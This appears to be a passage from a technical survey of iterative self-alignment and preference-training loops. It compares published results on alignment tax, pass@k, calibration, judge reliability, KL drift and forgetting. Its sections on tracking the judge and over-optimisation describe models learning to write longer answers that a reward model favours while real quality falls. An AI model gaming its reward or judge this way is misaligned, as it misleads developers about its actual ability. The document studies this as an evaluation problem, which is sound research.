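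The best evidence that a model can widen its own range comes from artificial tasks, where researchers control everything it has seen. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) describes models of 100 million parameters that learned from word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic steps. A solution counted only if every step was right. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42% when it used training problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the models could solve only occasionally. Problems with 17 to 20 steps were too hard for training on them to help reliably.

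*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a similar gain on symbol-rewriting puzzles. After reinforcement learning, a model solved new problems that the original model rarely solved, even with many more samples. Fine-tuning on correct samples, which is essentially iterative SFT, helped at first and then stalled. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning can combine known skills into new ones.

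Whether a combination counts as new depends partly on the definition. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards, or both. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the models trained on one method reached about 60% and 50% accuracy. The model trained on both passed 95%, mostly because it learned which method suited each puzzle. The models also got better at carrying out the methods they already had, but no new method appeared.

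Zhang and colleagues argue that the two sides have studied different problems. They say reinforcement learning sharpens existing ability on tasks that pretraining covered well, and extends ability when the problems are slightly too hard for the model. That fits most of these results, although the evidence that it extends ability comes largely from small models and artificial tasks. Self-rewarding and self-play mostly use ordinary requests, many of which the model can already handle, so sharpening seems more likely. These methods also lack a checker, so the model can learn to give the same wrong answer more consistently.

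### When a narrower range is a lost capability

A fall in pass@k can exaggerate how much ability a model has lost. Suppose that a model's chance of solving a problem drops from 5% to 1% per attempt. Pass@50 falls from 92% to 39%, which looks as if the ability has mostly gone. But with 256 attempts, the weaker model still succeeds 92% of the time. Needing about five times as many samples is a real loss of efficiency, but the model can still solve the problem. Plotting pass@k up to a much larger $k$ helps to distinguish solutions that have become rarer from those that have disappeared. If M3's curve catches up with M1's, the solutions have become rarer, but if it levels off lower down, some have probably gone or become too rare to matter.

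The sampling temperature can also make the loss look larger than it is. A sharpened model gives less varied answers at the same temperature, so the comparison should also include M3 at a higher one. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its answers were about as unpredictable as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's at large $k$, so reduced randomness explained only part of the gap.

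How much a real loss matters depends on how people use the model. Someone who reads a single answer to a maths question is better off with M3 in the made-up example, because its first answer is right far more often. Someone who samples 50 programs and runs tests to find one that works is better off with M1. So is a developer planning another round, because the loop can learn only from correct answers the model still produces. For that developer, a fall in pass@k at the number of samples used per prompt is a regression even if no user would notice it.

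Less variety can be harmless in the same way. If a model used to reach the answer of 48 grams by two methods and now always uses one, it has lost nothing of value, provided that method also works on other problems. Less variety is a loss when a request has many good answers, such as a request for a story or a list of possible diagnoses. It can also do harm when the answers are wrong. If a model makes many different mistakes, the most common of 50 answers is often still the right one, but if it keeps making the same mistake, the most common answer can be that mistake.

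Variety in the methods behind the answers may matter more than variety in wording. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* reports that reinforcement learning on puzzles made a model less likely to form hypotheses and backtrack. A bonus for unusual correct solutions restored these steps and raised pass@32 on hard maths problems by 7 points over ordinary reinforcement learning. In that case, the narrower style had kept the model from finding some solutions. A drop in diversity is therefore a reason to check pass@k and transfer, but it is evidence of a regression only if one of them also falls.

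### What the measurements cost

Sampling accounts for most of the cost. Sampling each GSM8K question once produces 1,319 answers per checkpoint, and sampling each 50 times produces 65,950. Yue and colleagues' test needed about 210,000 answers for each model. An evaluator can save money by sampling 100 answers to each of 200 questions, or 20,000 in total. But if 20% of those questions flip between right and wrong, the evaluator can reliably detect only a drop of about 8 points or more, by the formula for the smallest detectable drop.

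Measuring diversity takes little compute once the samples exist. An ordinary processor can count $n$-grams and equations, and computing embeddings takes one pass through a small network. Answers should first be cut to the same length, because long texts repeat more words and self-rewarding makes answers longer. Using equal numbers of answers from each model avoids the artefact described earlier. None of these measures reliably shows whether two solutions use different methods, so a few dozen solutions are worth reading as well.

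Entropy is another inexpensive measure. If a share $q_i$ of the samples gives final answer $i$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i.$$

The entropy $H$ of the sampled answers is 0 when all samples agree. If 40 of 50 samples give one answer and 10 give another, $H$ is 0.50 and $e^H$ is about 1.6, which one can read as the effective number of different answers. Evaluators can also compute entropy from the model's next-token probabilities and average it over the text. This captures variation in wording and reasoning too, but requires access to the probabilities.

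The same samples also give a measure of calibration, with the share of samples that agree on the most common answer as the model's confidence. The evaluator sorts the questions into groups $b$ by confidence and calculates the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of questions in a group and $N$ is the total. Suppose M1's most common answer has an average share of 60% and is right 60% of the time, while M3's has an average share of 90% and is right 70% of the time. M3 is more accurate but overconfident by 20 points. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning made models overconfident as their entropy collapsed. If rescaling M3's confidence on a separate set of questions removes the error, M3 still distinguishes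 likely answers from unlikely ones. If M3 is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, rescaling won't help, and the loss is more serious.

Transfer tests take the least compute to run, because one answer per question is often enough. The hard part is finding a task that needs the same skill as the training data but differs in form. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) asked models to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They tested the models on more numbers than in training and on expressions with unfamiliar structures, and found learning that pass@k alone did not reveal. A self-alignment developer could similarly report accuracy on MATH at each difficulty level. A ratio like group disparity would not show whether accuracy on the hard problems had fallen.

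## What the published checks found

Researchers who tested their loops for lost abilities reached conflicting conclusions, which don't always match the scores. The 2024 SPPO paper suggested an alignment tax, although its model finished above its starting average. Another paper that year reported no significant degradation for a model that finished below its starting average. Counting papers for and against a tax would therefore be misleading, and it is better to compare start and end scores. Self-Instruct provides no evidence on repeated rounds because it trained GPT-3 on its own text only once. Most of that evidence comes from preference loops, in which the model writes several answers and a judge picks a winner and a loser.

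### SPPO, DPO and IPO with the same judge

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, built SPPO around an outside judge. The name resembles self-play fine-tuning, but here the dataset supplies only prompts and no winning answers. In each round, the model writes five answers to each of about 20,000 prompts from a public collection called UltraFeedback. PairRM, a separate preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, compares the answers in pairs. Averaging the comparisons gives each answer $y$ an estimated win rate $\hat P(y)$, the chance that it beats another answer from the current model $M_t$. Training then takes the best and the worst answer and minimises, for each of them,

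$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{M_t}(y\mid x)}-\eta\Big(\hat P(y)-\tfrac12\Big)\right)^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the change. An answer that wins more than half the time should become more likely, and one that wins less than half the time should become less likely. Because each answer has its own target, the better answer should not become less likely, as it can under DPO.

Wu and colleagues ran three rounds from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a model that already followed instructions. They repeated the experiment with the DPO loss and with IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed gap between winner and loser instead of an ever larger one. The prompts and the judge stayed the same. These are the scores on the first Open LLM Leaderboard:

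| Model | Mean of six tests | Mean without TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 65.74 | 65.52 | 41.93 | 59.15 |
| SPPO, M2 | 66.67 | 66.12 | 43.82 | 58.84 |
| SPPO, M3 | 66.75 | 66.18 | 44.35 | 58.72 |
| SPPO, M4 | 66.40 | 65.69 | 42.68 | 58.45 |
| DPO, M2 | 65.62 | 65.06 | 40.33 | 59.41 |
| DPO, M3 | 65.38 | 64.89 | 39.95 | 59.03 |
| DPO, M4 | 64.52 | 63.85 | 32.30 | 59.00 |
| IPO, M2 | 66.52 | 66.11 | 43.75 | 59.04 |
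| IPO, M3 | 64.66 | 64.34 | 39.20 | 59.70 |
| IPO, M4 | 64.72 | 64.24 | 37.45 | 59.57 |

The paper reports that all three methods decline after the first or second round, which it says "may be attributed to the 'alignment tax' phenomenon". The loss is real for DPO, whose final model answered 127 fewer GSM8K questions correctly than M1. That drop is more than five standard errors even by the unpaired formula, and 101 of the 127 came in the third round. The MMLU score changed by only 0.15 points, so it would not have revealed the loss.

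The evidence against SPPO is much weaker. Its mean fell by 0.35 points in the third round, and four fifths of that came from GSM8K, where the model got 22 fewer questions right. If 20% of the answers changed between right and wrong, a drop of 22 questions is about 1.4 standard errors. The final model still has a higher mean than M1. Scores on two tests fell in every round, by a total of 0.7 points on MMLU and 1.2 on Winogrande. Under the same 20% assumption, the MMLU drop is borderline significant, while the Winogrande drop is within the range expected by chance because that test has far fewer questions.

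SPPO's decline also didn't recur with a second model. When training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the mean score rose in every round, from 68.37 to 70.29. More than half of that gain came from TruthfulQA, while GSM8K fell by a point and MMLU stayed level.

The comparison also included a model released by the company Snorkel, which had trained the same Mistral model with three rounds of iterative DPO, using the same prompts and judge. It scored 36.77 on GSM8K and 60.83 on MMLU, against 32.30 and 59.00 for Wu and colleagues' own DPO run, so nearly the same recipe produced GSM8K scores 4.5 points apart. Both GSM8K scores are well below SPPO's 42.68. Longer answers can't explain the gap, because the final SPPO and DPO models wrote answers of almost equal average length on the chat test AlpacaEval 2.0 (2,163 and 2,189 characters).

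### A decline on chat tests

Two years later, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, reported that SPPO degrades over successive rounds and offered a cure. They found that PairRM often declares a clear winner between two answers that mean almost the same thing, so training magnifies trivial differences. Their method pulls the win rate towards one half when the answers are similar:

$$\hat P_c=\tfrac12+(1-S)\Big(\hat P-\tfrac12\Big)$$

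$S$ is the similarity of the two answers' embeddings from a separate text-embedding model, and is 1 when they point in the same direction. If PairRM gives an answer a 90% win rate and $S$ is 0.95, the calibrated win rate is 52%. A second term in the loss keeps the model's internal representations of the two answers apart.

Chen and colleagues describe a decline on two tests in which an AI model grades chat answers. With Llama 3, SPPO's score on MT-Bench fell from 8.01 after the first round to 7.93 after the third. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, it fell from 31.0 to 29.8, which they call a "severe performance collapse". That drop equals about six requests and is well within chance. They give no scores on these tests for Llama 3 before SPPO, so the figures can't show whether the final model was worse than its seed. S-SPPO's scores rose slightly on both tests.

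Their one test of a checkable ability was GSM8K:

| Seed model | Before training | After SPPO | After S-SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 42.8 | 44.0 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.4 | 78.2 | 78.9 |

SPPO ended above the seed model in both cases, so calibration had no loss to prevent. For Llama 3, the 2024 paper reported a 1.0-point fall, while here the score rose by 1.8 points. These changes amount to 13 and 24 questions, and neither clearly exceeds chance. Calibration may make chat scores steadier, but these results don't show that it protects knowledge or reasoning.

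### A loop designed to limit the tax

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, set out to raise chat quality with as little alignment tax as possible. They started from openchat-3.5-0106, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, and used Starling-RM-34B, a much larger reward model, as the judge. Ordinary iterative DPO made the answers about three times as long as GPT-4's, so they added a term for length:

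$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

$\Delta$ is the usual gap between the two log-ratios, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $\alpha$ was 0.02. At the start of a round $\Delta$ is zero, so a pair of equally long answers has a weight of 0.5 in the update. If the winning answer is 100 tokens longer, the weight falls to 0.12. The model therefore learns less from answers that may have won because they were long.

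The loop worked well on chat. Against GPT-4 Preview on AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rate rose from 17.7% to 50.5%, after a statistical correction for answer length. The leaderboard results were less favourable. In the first iteration, the model trained on ready-made answers from a dataset called Nectar, so the seed model for the self-written rounds is the product of that iteration, listed here as M1:

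| Test | openchat | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 66.30 | 66.72 | 69.03 | 69.11 |
| HellaSwag | 82.82 | 80.37 | 78.86 | 78.29 |
| MMLU | 63.59 | 63.04 | 61.37 | 61.47 |
| TruthfulQA | 52.52 | 55.06 | 57.89 | 57.57 |
| Winogrande | 80.66 | 80.43 | 80.58 | 80.03 |
| GSM8K | 72.02 | 73.69 | 66.41 | 65.81 |
| Mean | 69.65 | 69.89 | 69.02 | 68.71 |

Liu and colleagues reported "no significant degradation", although they acknowledged weaker maths and called most other changes minor. But three of the drops between openchat and M3 are statistically significant. GSM8K fell by 6.2 points, HellaSwag by 4.5 and MMLU by 2.1. Even with unpaired standard errors, the $z$-values are 3.5, 8.1 and 3.7, and all three drops would remain significant after a correction for six tests. The mean score fell by only 0.9 points because ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA rose. Without TruthfulQA, it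 fell from 73.1 to 70.9.

The scores from each round also help to show when the losses occurred. More than half of the HellaSwag drop happened in the first iteration, before the model had trained on any of its own answers. The GSM8K score rose in that iteration and then fell 7.3 points in the next. Training on self-written answers may have caused that fall, but so may the length penalty, which began in the same round. The penalty might discourage the model from working through a problem step by step, although its chat answers stayed about as long as before. A run without the penalty could separate the two possible causes, but Liu and colleagues give leaderboard scores only for the version with it.

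### Loops that judge themselves

In the CREAM experiments, self-judging had done Llama 3 hardly any harm after two rounds. Wang and colleagues then continued to M6, and the result changed completely. The table compares plain self-rewarding with CREAM, their modified version, using the mean of the same five tests as before:

| Score | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | M6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop, mean | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
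| Plain loop, GSM8K | 78.39 | 78.01 | 77.48 | 75.83 | 64.22 | 59.29 |
| CREAM, mean | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |
| CREAM, GSM8K | 78.39 | 81.04 | 81.73 | 82.26 | 81.73 | 82.49 |

In the plain loop, all five scores fell, with drops ranging from 7.8 points on ARC-Challenge to 19.1 on GSM8K. The GSM8K drop is about 250 questions, far more than chance would produce. Most self-rewarding studies stop at M3, and anyone who had stopped there would have concluded that the method was safe for this model.

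CREAM has the current model and its predecessor each rank five answers. The consistency rate $C$ is, in effect, the share of answer pairs that they put in the same order. If they agree on seven of the ten possible pairs, $C$ is 0.7. The loss is then

$$C\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+(1-C)\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^{\text{swapped}},$$

where the second term treats the loser as the winner. When the two models often disagree, the terms largely cancel and the model learns little from its own rankings. Strangely, $C$ averaged only 0.39 in the first round, which gives the swapped pairs more weight than the original ones, and the scores still improved. Perhaps weaker training was enough to help. Wang and colleagues tested something close to this by cutting the ordinary DPO loss to a quarter of its weight. The mean at M3 was 81.3, slightly better than the plain loop's 80.7 but below CREAM's 83.4.

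These losses differ from the usual alignment tax, in which training on chat prompts, for example, can lower maths scores as a side effect. Here the prompts resembled the test questions, and the model was trained on the tested skills with unreliable labels.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran a gentler experiment and found almost no change. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on human-style answers and judging examples, then trained it for three rounds on 4,000 general prompts per round. They compared four ways of choosing the winner. In the first, the model wrote a judgement and a score. The second used its implicit reward, which is how much more probable an answer has become relative to a reference model. The third used an outside reward model called Skywork. Their own method trained the written and implicit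 judgements to agree, and used only the pairs on which they did. The first number in each cell is the score before the loop and the second is the score after three rounds:

| Judge | Win rate, corrected for length | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written judgement | 10.65 → 10.74 | 59.61 → 59.30 | 35.41 → 35.63 |
| Implicit reward | 10.66 → 14.15 | 59.65 → 59.61 | 37.45 → 37.68 |
| Outside reward model | 10.18 → 15.91 | 59.34 → 59.39 | 37.23 → 35.10 |
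| Both internal judges agree | 10.81 → 24.92 | 59.96 → 59.73 | 36.62 → 36.47 |

Zhou and colleagues call the changes in MMLU and GSM8K negligible, and the scores support this. The largest change was a 2.1-point drop on GSM8K with the outside judge. The four runs' starting GSM8K scores differed by almost as much, 2.0 points, even though all four began with the same fine-tuning recipe. In a second set of runs, from Mistral-7B-Instruct, GSM8K scores changed by less than half a point and MMLU scores by less than 0.3 points.

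They credit a small learning rate and prompts that were unlike the two tests. The first row is weak evidence that self-rewarding is safe, because that loop barely changed the win rate either. The last row is more convincing, since the win rate rose by 14 points with almost no measured regression. The written judgements were right only about half the time on a standard test of reward models, which is no better than chance. Poor judging alone therefore doesn't necessarily damage knowledge or maths within three rounds of light training.

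*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes DICE, another loop that uses the implicit reward. DICE mixes older preference data into each round, partly to keep the model from forgetting what it knew. The researchers evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, neither of which measures whether the model kept its factual knowledge. Even performance on the training goal fell in the third round, with the length-corrected win rate dropping from 27.55% to 20.61% for a Llama 3 model and from 20.71% to 14.02% for Zephyr, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B.

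A control in the same paper suggests that repeated preference training can lower a model's win rate even when the model writes none of the training text. Zephyr went through two rounds of DPO on a fixed set of existing preference pairs. Its win rate was 12.69% at the start, 13.40% after one round and 4.96% after two. The Llama 3 model, however, improved slightly in both rounds of the same control.

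### The record side by side

The next table lists the change in percentage points from the seed model to the last model in each loop. "Rounds" counts only rounds in which the model trained on its own answers, and a dash means the researchers reported no score.

| Loop | Seed model | Judge | Rounds | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, Yuan and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | Itself | 2 | 0.0 | −2.6 |
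| Self-play fine-tuning, 2024 | Mistral 7B | None | 4 | −0.9 | +12.2 |
| Self-play fine-tuning, 2026 rerun | Mistral 7B | None | 5 | −3.3 | +9.7 |
| SPPO, Wu and colleagues | Mistral 7B | PairRM | 3 | −0.7 | +0.8 |
| SPPO, same paper | Llama 3 8B | PairRM | 3 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| DPO, same paper | Mistral 7B | PairRM | 3 | −0.2 | −9.6 |
| IPO, same paper | Mistral 7B | PairRM | 3 | +0.4 | −4.5 |
| S-SPPO, Chen and colleagues | Mistral 7B | PairRM | 3 | – | +1.4 |
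| S-SPPO, same paper | Llama 3 8B | PairRM | 3 | – | +2.5 |
| DPO with length penalty, Liu and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Starling | 2 | −1.6 | −7.9 |
| Plain self-rewarding, Wang and colleagues | Llama 2 | Itself | 2 | – | −1.7 |
| Plain self-rewarding, same paper | Llama 3 | Itself | 5 | – | −19.1 |
| Outside judge, same paper | Llama 2 | InternLM2 and test labels | 2 | – | +5.7 |
| Outside judge, same paper | Llama 3 | InternLM2 and test labels | 2 | – | −2.4 |
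| CREAM, same paper | Llama 3 | Itself | 5 | – | +4.1 |
| Written judgement, Zhou and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Itself | 3 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Implicit reward, same paper | Mistral 7B | Itself | 3 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Outside reward model, same paper | Mistral 7B | Skywork | 3 | +0.1 | −2.1 |
| Agreeing judges, same paper | Mistral 7B | Itself | 3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from changes too small to measure reliably. Eleven of the 19 changes on GSM8K are smaller than 3.1 points, the smallest drop the test can reliably detect when 20% of the answers flip. Of the other eight, four are gains and four are losses. MMLU fell by more than a point in only two of the twelve loops with an MMLU score. Llama 2's mean score over five tests fell by 9.3 points, but GSM8K alone would understate the harm because the model got few GSM8K questions right to begin with.

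### Why the results differ

Results are hard to compare across studies because the models, prompts, losses and learning rates all differ. Comparisons within a single study are more useful, and they support some explanations much better than others.

The choice of tests and reference checkpoint clearly affects whether a model appears to have regressed. SPPO's final Mistral model has a lower mean than M2 and M3 but a higher one than M1. In the DPO run from the same paper, the mean falls from 65.7 to 64.5 when the maths test GSM8K is included, but rises from 70.5 to 71.0 when it is left out.

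There is also good evidence that the number of rounds matters, because a run can be compared with its own earlier rounds. Llama 3 improved after one round of plain self-rewarding but had lost nearly 12 points on average after five. With DPO and PairRM, GSM8K fell two points over the first two rounds and almost eight in the third. In the 2026 rerun of self-play, MMLU was still slightly above its starting score after three rounds. Findings of "no tax" after two or three rounds therefore can't be extended to longer runs. But more rounds also mean more training steps, and none of these studies compared several rounds with one long round on the same amount of data. Extra rounds don't always do harm, since CREAM ended above its seed model after five.

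Wu and colleagues' experiment also suggests that the choice of loss function affects regressions. SPPO, DPO and IPO shared a seed model, prompts and a judge, and only SPPO avoided a large drop on GSM8K. Snorkel's separate DPO model also lost 5 points on that test, so an unlucky run is a less likely explanation for the DPO result. The researchers tuned the settings for each loss separately, so differences in those settings could also have contributed. DPO doesn't always cause a regression, since Zhou and colleagues used it for three rounds without a clear one.

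Self-judging is a weaker explanation for the large GSM8K losses than it first appears, because three of the four came from loops with an outside judge. In Zhou and colleagues' runs, scores fell noticeably only with the outside judge. Llama 3's GSM8K score at M3 was also lower with Wang and colleagues' outside judge than with self-judging. An outside judge did rescue Llama 2, but that judge had access to the tests' answer labels.

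An outside judge is not necessarily more accurate than the model judging itself. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (DICE) compares several judges with GPT-4o on 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers. Agreement was 69.8% for Zephyr's own implicit reward, 65.6% for an outside model trained on 555,000 comparisons, and 62.4% for a reward model trained on the same data as Zephyr. With only 500 pairs, the four-point gap between the first two could be chance, but the outside model was at least not clearly better. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4o's preferences, so a judge can score well and still miss arithmetic errors.

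There is little evidence on whether a base model or a tuned model is the safer start, because nearly all the loops began with a tuned model. The 2026 rerun of self-play used both, and MMLU fell only from the tuned start, but each result comes from a single run. Comparing Mistral or Llama 2 with Llama 3 doesn't isolate the effect of starting ability, because the models' pretraining also differs. Llama 2 declined almost at once under plain self-rewarding, while Llama 3 took longer to decline. A stronger model may produce better answers and rankings at first, so that errors take longer to build up.

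Maths prompts may explain why GSM8K scores changed more in some studies than in others, but none of these studies varied the share of maths prompts while keeping everything else the same. Wang and colleagues trained on GSM8K-style questions, and the score fell by 19.1 points in the plain loop and rose by 4.1 with CREAM. Zhou and colleagues used general prompts, and the score hardly changed. These results would make sense if the prompts determined which skills changed and the quality of the rankings determined the direction. But Wang and colleagues also used twice the learning rate, more prompts per round and two more rounds. Leaving out maths doesn't always prevent a drop, because Liu and colleagues' loop lost almost 8 points on GSM8K with a varied set of chat prompts.

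## Finding the cause of a drop and testing a remedy

Published runs differ in too many ways to isolate most causes of a drop. But a developer who has confirmed a drop in their own model can use the saved checkpoints to see what else changed in the round when the score fell, then rerun the training with one thing altered to test whether it mattered.

### Four possible causes

| Possible cause | What to record in each round | Result that points to it |
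|---|---|---|
| Drift away from M1 | KL divergence from M1 | Runs that drift further lose more, whatever the judge and the prompts |
| A faulty self-judge | Its agreement with known labels, and the length of the answers | Agreement falls or length jumps before the score drops, and a better judge of the same answers prevents the drop |
| Over-optimisation of the trained task | The reward, and accuracy on new questions of the trained type | The reward keeps rising while accuracy on new questions falls |
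| Interference with unrelated knowledge | Accuracy on trained and untrained abilities | The trained ability improves and others fall, and different training prompts damage different abilities |

KL divergence measures how far one model's probabilities have moved from another's. For M3 and M1 on a prompt $x$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{M3}\,\|\,\pi_{M1})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{M3}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{M3}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{M1}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

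where the average runs over answers $y$ that M3 writes. Suppose M1 gives two possible answers 60% and 40%, and M3 gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.6)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.4)$, or about 0.23. It would be zero if the models agreed. To estimate it, the evaluator has M3 answer a few hundred prompts, computes the log-probability of each answer under both models and averages the differences. Longer answers accumulate larger differences, so an average per token is useful too. The prompts should include some from the tests on which M3 got worse, because a model can stay close to M1 on chat while changing a lot on chemistry.

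No particular amount of drift is known to be harmful. *RL's Razor* (2025) argues that training should explicitly minimise KL divergence from the base model to avoid forgetting, but in *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues found that more divergence did not always go with more forgetting. A high KL is therefore a reason to rerun the round with the model held closer to M1, since only the rerun can show whether drift caused the loss.

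### Tracking the judge

To check a self-judge, the evaluator needs pairs of answers with known labels, such as one correct and one incorrect solution to the same maths problem. It helps to have two sets of pairs. The M1, M2 and M3 judges all score a fixed set, which shows whether judging itself has got worse. Each judge also scores a fresh set drawn from its own model's latest answers, which shows whether it can still judge the answers it now has to rank. If M3 agrees with 70% of the labels on the fixed set, as M1 did, but only 58% on its own new answers, its judging hasn't deteriorated, but its answers are now of a kind it judges poorly.

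Answer length is easier to track. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, repeated SPPO on Mistral 7B with the outside judge PairRM and kept going for nine rounds. These are some of the results on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Round | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0 | 26.4 | 1,802 |
| 3 | 29.8 | 29.2 | 2,051 |
| 6 | 31.0 | 28.0 | 2,435 |
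| 8 | 28.3 | 22.9 | 2,691 |
| 9 | 28.6 | 24.5 | 3,402 |

The raw win rate peaked in the sixth round and the corrected one in the third. A developer who looked only at the raw figure would have kept training for three more rounds, although the changes between those rounds are small enough to be chance. The later decline is clearer, and answers were growing quickly by then, which suggests that the model was learning to write answers that PairRM ranked higher but the AlpacaEval grader didn't. Some questions need longer answers, so growing length doesn't prove that the judge is at fault. A developer can check this quickly by giving the judge pairs in which the shorter answer is correct and the longer one is wrong.

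### When the trained task itself gets worse

Training can also harm the ability it targets, even when no model acts as judge. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to write code. Each model wrote 16 programs per problem, an automatic grader marked each program pass or fail, and reinforcement learning made the passing programs more likely. Training ran in ten campaigns of 20 steps, each starting from the model the previous one had produced. On average, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 peaked at 34.3% during a campaign and fell to 16.6% by the end of it. At the end of the tenth campaign, the model averaged 11.8% over five seeds, compared with 25.0% before this training.

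Lin tested KL penalties in separate runs, with campaigns of 50 steps. Each cell gives pass@1 at the start, at the peak and at the end:

| Penalty | Campaign 1 | Campaign 2 | Campaign 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 → 100 → 6 | 63 → 96 → 75 | 69 → 100 → 22 |
| Constant | 25 → 100 → 7 | 56 → 100 → 10 | 75 → 94 → 8 |
| Increasing | 31 → 100 → 0 | 63 → 100 → 6 | 63 → 100 → 0 |

Neither penalty prevented the fall. Lin suggests that in later campaigns the penalty kept the model close to a reference that had already deteriorated. That can't explain the fall in the first campaign, when the reference was still the original model.

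But these scores may not measure ability well. With the constant penalty, the model finished the first campaign at 7% and opened the second at 56%, although the second campaign started from the first one's checkpoint. A model that had lost the skill couldn't do this unless the new problems were far easier. The model wrote 16 programs per problem, and all nine starting scores are multiples of one sixteenth, to the nearest percent, so some scores may come from a single problem. With scores that noisy, the highest of 20 scores will usually be well above the last even if the model hasn't changed. For models trained without a penalty for five campaigns, Lin reports 12.3% at the end of the last campaign but 41.5% in a re-evaluation on Python problems of matched difficulty.

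The clearest sign of a real collapse is one uninterrupted 200-step run, in which pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% by step 50 and then fell to nearly zero. But the checkpoint from step 150, which Lin calls collapsed, averaged 24% over the next 20 steps of training, compared with 27% for the checkpoint from the peak. Over-optimisation may well have happened in these runs, but confirming it would require testing every checkpoint on the same few hundred held-out problems.

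### Suppression and erasure

An ability that scores worse on tests may still be in the network, even if the evaluator has ruled out format as the cause and found the round in which the loss began. Training can suppress an ability, so that the model no longer uses it, or erase the internal features it depends on. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguished suppression from erasure using an artificial language whose rules they knew completely.

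In their main experiment, the language has 24 symbols. Each symbol can expand into any of six pairs of lower-level symbols, like an idea with six possible phrasings. Four levels of expansion turn one symbol into a sequence of 16 tokens. Luo and colleagues trained a small transformer of 12.6 million parameters on this language, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six expansions for each symbol. The fine-tuning data contained no new expansions, so the model only had to learn to stop using the other three.

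They tracked three things:

- how often the model used a deleted rule in the sequences it wrote, which began at about 50%
- how similar its internal representation stayed when they replaced an allowed expansion in the input with a deleted one of the same meaning
- how well it predicted the next token when the earlier text contained deleted rules but the right continuation didn't.

The model soon stopped writing the deleted rules, but it still treated them as synonyms of the allowed ones and could use them to predict what came next. The representations of the deleted and allowed rules became distinct only after orders of magnitude more training, and the predictions got worse at about the same time.

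The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate $\eta$. If every update pushes a parameter in the same direction, it moves a distance of about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If the updates point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the distance is about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The time needed to cover a given distance is therefore

$$t_{\text{steady}}\propto\frac{1}{\eta},\qquad t_{\text{random}}\propto\frac{1}{\eta^2}.$$

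Suppression followed the first pattern and erasure followed the second, so accumulated noise in the updates seems to have caused the erasure. Luo and colleagues checked this by changing the loss function so it no longer lowered the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The representations decayed at the same pace, so the slow erasure came from drift, not from continued pressure against the deleted rules.

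This suggests that slower training would help. If the learning rate were cut to a third, the intended change would take three times as many steps, but erasure would take nine times as many.

The separation is less pronounced in ordinary language. Luo and colleagues trained a model of about 34 million parameters on passages that mixed English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model had stopped writing French well before step 100, and its representations of French began to deteriorate after about that point. English and Turkish gave a similar result. In code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the two stages appeared only in limited cases. Nobody has measured how far through these stages two or three rounds of self-alignment take a model of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

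### A recovery test

A model should regain a suppressed ability much faster than it could learn that ability from scratch. The quickest way to test this is to put a few worked examples in the prompt. If M3 matches M1, the ability is still there, but if it doesn't, the result is inconclusive. For example, when Luo and colleagues gave their fine-tuned model a text full of deleted rules to continue, it still wrote almost none, even though its representations were intact.

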